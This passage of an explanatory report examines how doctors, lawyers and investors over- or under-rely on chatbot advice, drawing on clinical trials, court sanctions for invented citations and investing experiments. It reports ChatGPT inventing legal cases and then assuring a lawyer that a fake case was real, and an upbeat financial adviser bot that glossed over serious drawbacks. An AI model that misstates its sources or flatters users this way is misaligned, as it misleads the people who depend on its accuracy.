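The doctors missed 61 chances to gain from good advice and lost 17 right answers to bad advice, so under-reliance hurt their accuracy more than over-reliance. (The other six overturned answers must come from cases where CORA agreed with the doctor, so its advice doesn't explain them.) CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so a doctor who had accepted every answer would have scored about five points higher than the group.

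That is a poor argument for accepting everything a chatbot says in a clinic, where some errors matter far more than others and nobody supplies the relevant facts in advance.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Doctors' decisions to follow CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations backed it up.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
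|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it covers the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed to settle the question. Chanda and colleagues warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than none because it makes the answer look verifiable.

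The figures don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The researchers did not randomise which answers came with supportive passages, and doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passages, despite instructions to judge the two separately. In that case, the rating would partly result from the doctor being persuaded, rather than explain it.

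The wrong-advice groups are also small. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so the association is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Every doctor also got a second look at every question, and no group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from thinking again. No group saw CORA's answers without citations either, so we can't tell from this study whether citations did more good than harm.

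On average, it made sense to trust an answer that seemed well supported. When only the doctor or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and in 50 of 75 without it. The doctors' main mistake in the cases without apparent support was rejecting CORA's answers too often.

CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. GPT-5 with the same search system scored 93.0% on the wider question set. A stronger model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow, but the study doesn't show how they would respond to the remaining ones.

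### Trials with planted errors

Randomised trials can show more directly that wrong advice causes mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half were offered recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately added to three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

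Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points.

No group worked without ChatGPT, however, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. It also can't measure the value of AI training, because everyone was trained. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm.

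Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an additional safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights might work less well in practice, because planted errors are easier for another model to spot than natural ones, which LLMs can share.

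Planted errors also make bad advice far more common than it usually is. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) instead studied errors that an assistant made on its own. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An LLM-based assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations, and ran unseen in the background in the rest.

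When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave it as their first diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Doctors would therefore have made many of the same mistakes without the assistant. The 17-point gap suggests some over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant.

The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. This difference probably overstates the benefit, because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

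### How much does experience protect?

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology trainees in Turkey written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and randomly assigned each trainee to a set of versions.

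| Chose the right next step | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced trainees also trusted the wrong estimates much less, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage trainees. But each group had only ten people, and an LLM had written the cases. The advanced trainees had more years of training and had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so it is unclear which protected them.

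Long experience does not always protect doctors from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI image-reading tool, not a chatbot. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have made the experts less cautious.

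Restricting LLMs to senior doctors would also give up much of the benefit. Less experienced doctors have the most to gain from LLMs, though they are often the least able to recognise a bad answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. When the LLM missed the right diagnosis, doctors' performance often failed to improve or got worse. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, found that non-specialists made the right treatment decision 60.0% of the time alone and 84.6% of the time with an LLM.

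Doctors can also improve on bad advice without rejecting it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care doctors difficult cases and recommendations from a predictive model, again not a chatbot. If the doctors had always followed a single recommended treatment, they would have made the best choice 31.8% of the time. With the advice, they made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and those choices were often better.

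### Do doctors make fewer errors with an LLM?

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that access to an LLM did not significantly improve diagnosis in an early trial of 50 doctors, although the LLM did better by itself. In a later trial, an LLM improved doctors' decisions about treatment and risk. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

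Doctors who use an LLM often do no better than the LLM alone, which suggests that they reject some of its good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion about medical AI in general. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

The largest test in real clinics took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o and checked the medical record as the clinician filled it in. A green light meant no concerns, a yellow light offered optional advice, and a red light opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

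Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

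*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in the same network. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a harmful event. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

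Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. These records are weaker evidence than patients' health, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and better notes may partly reflect better writing.

The trial also gives rare evidence on reliance in live care. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those must have involved advice the experts considered safe, so the main problem was probably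 under-reliance.

### Why the results differ

Bad advice was much more common in the planted-error trials than in the clinics, and this alone could reverse the result. Suppose a doctor is right 70.8% of the time alone and has the RAIR and RSR that Chanda and colleagues measured. If p is the LLM's accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the change in the doctor's accuracy is:

0.643 × 0.292 × p − 0.354 × 0.708 × (1 − p)

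The first part is the gain from accepting right advice, and the second is the loss from accepting wrong advice. The doctor gains about 13 points with an LLM that is right 87.5% of the time and loses about 3 with one that is right half the time. The break-even accuracy is about 57%. Real doctors might become more cautious if they noticed that half the advice was wrong, but those in the planted-error trials had only six cases in which to notice this.

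AI Consult also commented later in the decision, after Penda's clinicians had entered their own findings and plans, much like the studies in which people commit to an answer before they see advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. But Everett and colleagues found a benefit with either order, which suggests that timing is only part of the explanation.

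Penda's clinicians also got help without having to ask for it. An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when they clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version checked every visit but interrupted only for serious concerns. Penda's staff raised the threshold for red alerts after finding during testing that clinicians ignored them when there were too many. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year, so they may have had more to gain from the tool than fully qualified doctors.

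The form of the advice can also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time if they saw it at the top of a list of five, but only about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 itself being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

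### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of this in only one study, which involved software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. After clinics introduced the software, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from reasoning about a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

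The Penda study contains a small sign of the opposite. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid the errors, or only to write notes that didn't trigger the alert. Nobody then tested how well they worked without the tool.

Trainees may face a different risk, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling. A trainee who lets an LLM do the reasoning may never learn to do it. Comparing the same trainees before and after they start using AI would not detect this, because they had no skill to lose. Researchers would need to compare them with trainees who learned without AI.

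## How has over-reliance on chatbots caused harm in law?

Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings that contained material an AI had made up. Yet an invented case should be easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because lawyers normally say where to find the cases they cite, so the judge and the other side can look them up.

### How invented cases reached a court

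Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because he had filed it too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts. He wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a "super search engine".

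Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It gave him the conclusion he wanted and general descriptions of the law, but no cases. He then asked for supporting cases, with prompts such as "show me more cases", and the chatbot made them up. Six of the decisions his side cited did not exist.

ChatGPT gave him only summaries and excerpts. He searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. The order doesn't make clear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.

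Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had checked its style but read none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The case begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking.

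Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. His first affidavit suggested that answers like this had misled him before he filed. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. On either account, ChatGPT confirmed a case it had made up, so Schwartz could not verify the case without looking it up elsewhere.

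Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. It is hard to say how much the fake cases hurt Mata. On the same day, Castel dismissed his claim because it was filed too late, and genuine research might not have saved it. The other side and the court did lose time.

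Over-reliance explains only the start of the case. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, and that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. By late April, they had good reason to know something was wrong, but they still defended the cited cases.

### Why nobody looked the cases up

A full citation makes a case look already checked. Schwartz said the fake decisions had captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. The doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and a polished brief may reassure a lawyer just as easily.

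Checking a citation takes only a minute or two, so the effort is a poor excuse for not doing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that takes a citation and finds the case. Given what a lawyer and a client stand to lose, the check is worth making even if very few citations are fake. Lawyers who skip it probably think it unnecessary, as Schwartz did when he assumed that ChatGPT could not invent a case.

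Each lawyer on a case can also easily assume that another has done the checking. LoDuca, the only lawyer who signed the document, knew the least about it. He relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

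A late draft leaves little time to check, but deadlines don't explain every case. Mata's lawyers asked for an extra month and got it. Lawyers explaining themselves to a judge also have a reason to blame a lack of time, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much time pressure matters.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected court decisions of this kind since April 2025. By November 23, 2026, he had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

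Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database's own page, that for a case to be included, the court must discuss the use of AI more than in passing and must find, or at least imply, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's complaint about a fake citation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

Most entries involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks reports. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted the US entries.

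| Who relied on the material (US) | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% |

The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. This doesn't mean that lawyers became more careless or chatbots less accurate, because the count depends on three things:

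recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court catches and discusses

The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file, how many contain an invention, or how many of those courts discuss. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 such documents, 2% contain an invention, and courts discuss 10% of those, which produces 200 recorded cases. If lawyers later file 400,000 and only 0.5% contain an invention, the count is still 200, although the error rate has fallen by three-quarters. The database also misses fake citations in cases that settle before a judge comments on them, and its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

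The count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since use of AI in legal work has been growing. But the latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, and a court may rule on a filing months after someone wrote it.

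Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", and he is surely right when they are compared with the millions of documents people file in court. The comparison is less reassuring if many fabrications go unnoticed, or if AI is introducing errors that don't involve a fake case.

Counts from Britain are smaller and use different definitions. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another, a police officer had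 asked Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement, which is a serious misuse of AI but not over-reliance on a wrong answer.

### What the penalties depend on

Penalties have grown since Mata, at least in the worst cases. The largest US award involving lawyers totaled $110,204, under orders of December 2025 and March 2026 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup. The median is much lower, at $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer entries that record an amount, including awards of legal fees.

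Suspension can harm a lawyer much more than a fine. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension from practice before it. Mullane's decision in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026) records that the immigration authorities then suspended one of the lawyers from their own courts for the same period. The grounds were the invented material in his brief and his false statements to the court about his use of AI, though he denied knowingly misleading anyone.

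In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. She had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, had neglected clients and had committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Her suspension is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for four fake citations alone.

Courts often punish lawyers more severely for how they respond once an error is found than for the error itself. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lnu* that it might have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct the brief. Another appeals court made a similar point in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), where it fined a lawyer $2,500. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors quickly, but the incentive is uneven. According to UIC Law Library's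 *Oozing Into the Courts*, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel in a bankruptcy dispute responded to a brief with numerous false citations by reminding the lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

### Do specialist legal tools solve the problem?

Many legal research tools search a database of real law and then have an LLM write an answer from the results. This should prevent most invented cases, but the LLM can still misread a real case.

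In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 versions of tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They asked more than 200 legal questions, some based on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, which they tested without a legal database, did so 43% of the time.

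Those rates include answers that cite a real case for something that isn't in it, so they are much higher than the share of answers with a non-existent case. They also come from tests of products that the companies have since replaced. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI tested ChatGPT on legal research questions, and it scored 80%, compared with 71% for human lawyers, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. This test used different questions and scoring from the earlier one, so we can't compare the results to work out how much hallucination rates have fallen.

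The errors that remain may be harder to see. Hicks describes a newer test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which AI models wrote legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A judge would have no reason to suspect a hallucination in such a brief, so the brief would be unlikely to appear in Charlotin's database. Part of the recent fall in recorded cases could therefore reflect a shift to less visible errors.

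Lawyers using specialist tools have also ended up in the database. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries name the tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. A law firm therefore can't prevent the problem just by banning ChatGPT, though the counts can't be used to compare the tools' safety because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and the court warned that risks remain even with tools from trusted providers.

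### Faster work, and sometimes better work

Randomised trials with law students give a fairer picture of how AI affects legal work than court records, which contain only the failures. However, the students had no real clients.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 cut the time for each task by about 12% to 32%. It improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and where it helped, the weakest students gained most.

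A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), found larger improvements in quality. Schwarcz and colleagues assigned students to work with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Those who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, which suggests that looking up sources helps reduce them.

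Neither trial measured whether the students could tell good advice from bad, as RAIR and RSR do. But the time savings affect whether lawyers have time to check the AI's work. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour drafting job by a quarter, or two and a half hours. If the draft cites 20 cases and a lawyer spends five minutes confirming that each one exists and supports the point, the check takes an hour and 40 minutes. The lawyer still saves 50 minutes. A firm that bills or schedules as if the lawyer saved the full two and a half hours leaves no time for the check.

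### Would people act on a chatbot's legal advice?

A lawyer who cites a fake case usually has an opponent who wants to expose it, but nobody is looking for mistakes in the advice a chatbot gives someone about whether to put up a fence.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 adults in the UK. They wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law and got answers from ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers with expertise in those areas. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

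| Average confidence in acting on the advice | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice when the researchers hid the source, though the gap was only a quarter to half a point. When the researchers showed the source, there was no significant difference, so labeling advice as a lawyer's did not make people prefer it.

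In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer. Their discrimination score was 0.59, which is better than guessing (0.5) but too low to rely on.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the preference for ChatGPT isn't by itself evidence of over-reliance. But one of their examples suggests why it could be risky. A person asked about a council that had rejected their plans for a metal fence, and ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence normally needs no planning permission if it meets the height rules, which don't limit its material or colour, and listed exceptions such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right and no exception applied, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice would have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

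Another question mentioned an offence under a "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT explained what that law prohibited, as if a law with that name existed. The lawyer guessed which Act the person meant and said it was a guess. Admitting uncertainty like this makes advice more accurate, but may make readers less confident in it. ChatGPT's answers were also shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, although they scored as harder to read. The experiment can't separate these possible causes, and the participants weren't facing these legal problems themselves.

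### People without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants stand to gain the most from a chatbot's help, but they are also the least protected against its errors. Hicks lists four kinds of mistake and how each can be caught. Some are much easier than others for someone without a lawyer to find.

| Mistake | What catches it | Could someone without a lawyer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation search | Yes, in minutes |
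| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | Sometimes |
| A court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later rulings, usually paid | Often not |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Rarely |

Judges tend to be lenient with non-lawyers over fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented people in the US who had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, the largest for more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of them were also vexatious litigants, and that the hallucinations were often only one reason for the sanction. For most people, losing a winnable case is a greater danger than a fine. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called it a scandal that AI tools had "betrayed" so many people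 who could not afford a lawyer.

Many more people are now going to court without a lawyer. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits for their working paper *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was about 11% for two decades, but reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, in the 2025 fiscal year, The Decoder reports. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise, but people are clearly using them to sue. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

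These litigants are no more likely to win than before, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If the success rate stays constant while the number of cases grows, more people win, but more also lose. For example, if 5% of 20,000 people won before and 5% of 40,000 win now, the number of winners rises from 1,000 to 2,000 and the number of losers from 19,000 to 38,000. Each loser may have spent months on the case and paid a $405 filing fee, and the people they sued had to defend themselves. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the new cases deserved a hearing, which the win rate doesn't measure.

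Chatbots do give some people better access to the courts. Zhong, a Google engineering manager who speaks English as a second language and sued with his son, told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). It let him draft and file briefs without legal training, and he had some early success. Because he works in software, he is probably better able than most litigants to get good results from a chatbot.

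As with medical advice, the harm depends largely on what the person would do without a chatbot. A tenant who ignores an eviction claim will often lose by default, so even a flawed reply may improve their chances. Someone who already has a lawyer or a settlement has more to lose. Bloomberg Law describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

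## What happens when people take financial advice from a chatbot?

A lawyer can check a citation in minutes, but someone who invests on a chatbot's advice may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. Even a loss doesn't prove that it was bad, because sound investments can also lose money.

Many people ask chatbots for financial advice, though estimates vary widely. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites two American surveys. J.D. Power, a market research company, found that 51% of 4,000 consumers had used AI for financial advice or information. Gallup found that 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude, while 32% had consulted a professional. J.D. Power's question was broader, so someone who had only asked a chatbot what an index fund is could have answered yes.

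### Sixty people playing investors

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether an LLM could help people choose suitable shares. They recruited 64 people through a university, all interested in investing, and analysed the results of 60. Each participant read a short description of an invented investor and played that person. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, another wanted a steady income from dividends, and the third took risks on undervalued companies whose fortunes follow the economy.

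The LLM first asked questions to find out the investor's three main preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Every participant did this twice, each time with a different version of the adviser.

A financial expert had scored each company from 0 to 3, according to how many of the investor's preferences it met. The researchers compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For four companies with no ties, the formula is:

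correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

If the expert ranks the companies A, B, C, D and the participant ranks them B, A, C, D, two companies are each one place out. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.8. If the participant instead swaps the best and worst companies, each of those is three places out and the correlation is −0.8.

| Average correlation with the expert's ranking | All participants | Adviser understood the investor | Adviser misread the investor |
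|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

An adviser with no information about the investor barely helped. One that correctly recorded at least two of the investor's three preferences helped substantially, and the rise from 0.11 to 0.48 was statistically significant. When the personalised adviser recorded fewer than two correctly, participants tended to prefer the less suitable companies.

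Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong shares. That is plausible, but the −0.23 doesn't prove it. The averages imply that only about seven of the 29 people who used this adviser were in the misread group. Some participants also confused basic ideas, such as growth shares and value shares. Someone who misunderstood the investor's description could have given the adviser wrong answers and then ranked the companies badly, whatever the adviser told them.

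The LLM caused some of the misreadings itself. It sometimes recorded preferences that participants had never expressed, especially when they were unsure or contradicted themselves. For example, a participant might ask for companies that sell non-essential goods but also for companies that don't depend on the state of the economy. Across all versions, the LLM captured 70% of preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert who followed the same instructions and 50% for guessing. For the risk-taking investor, the LLM captured 53% and the expert 89%, though the expert interviewed only three participants for each profile.

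### People liked the cheerful adviser more

Participants could hardly tell the personalised adviser from the one that had no information about them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the personalised adviser 5.7 for how well it understood their needs and the other adviser 5.8. For how content they felt relying on each, the scores were 5.2 and 5.1. Only one of seven questions showed a significant difference, with participants saying the personalised adviser supplied more of the financial knowledge they needed.

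A separate group of 31 people compared two personalised advisers, an extroverted one that was upbeat and agreeable and a conscientious one that was reserved and cautious. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating it 5.5 against 4.9, but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). The extroverted adviser used more positive language, and the researchers found from reading the conversations that it overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser gave a more balanced view but sounded less confident.

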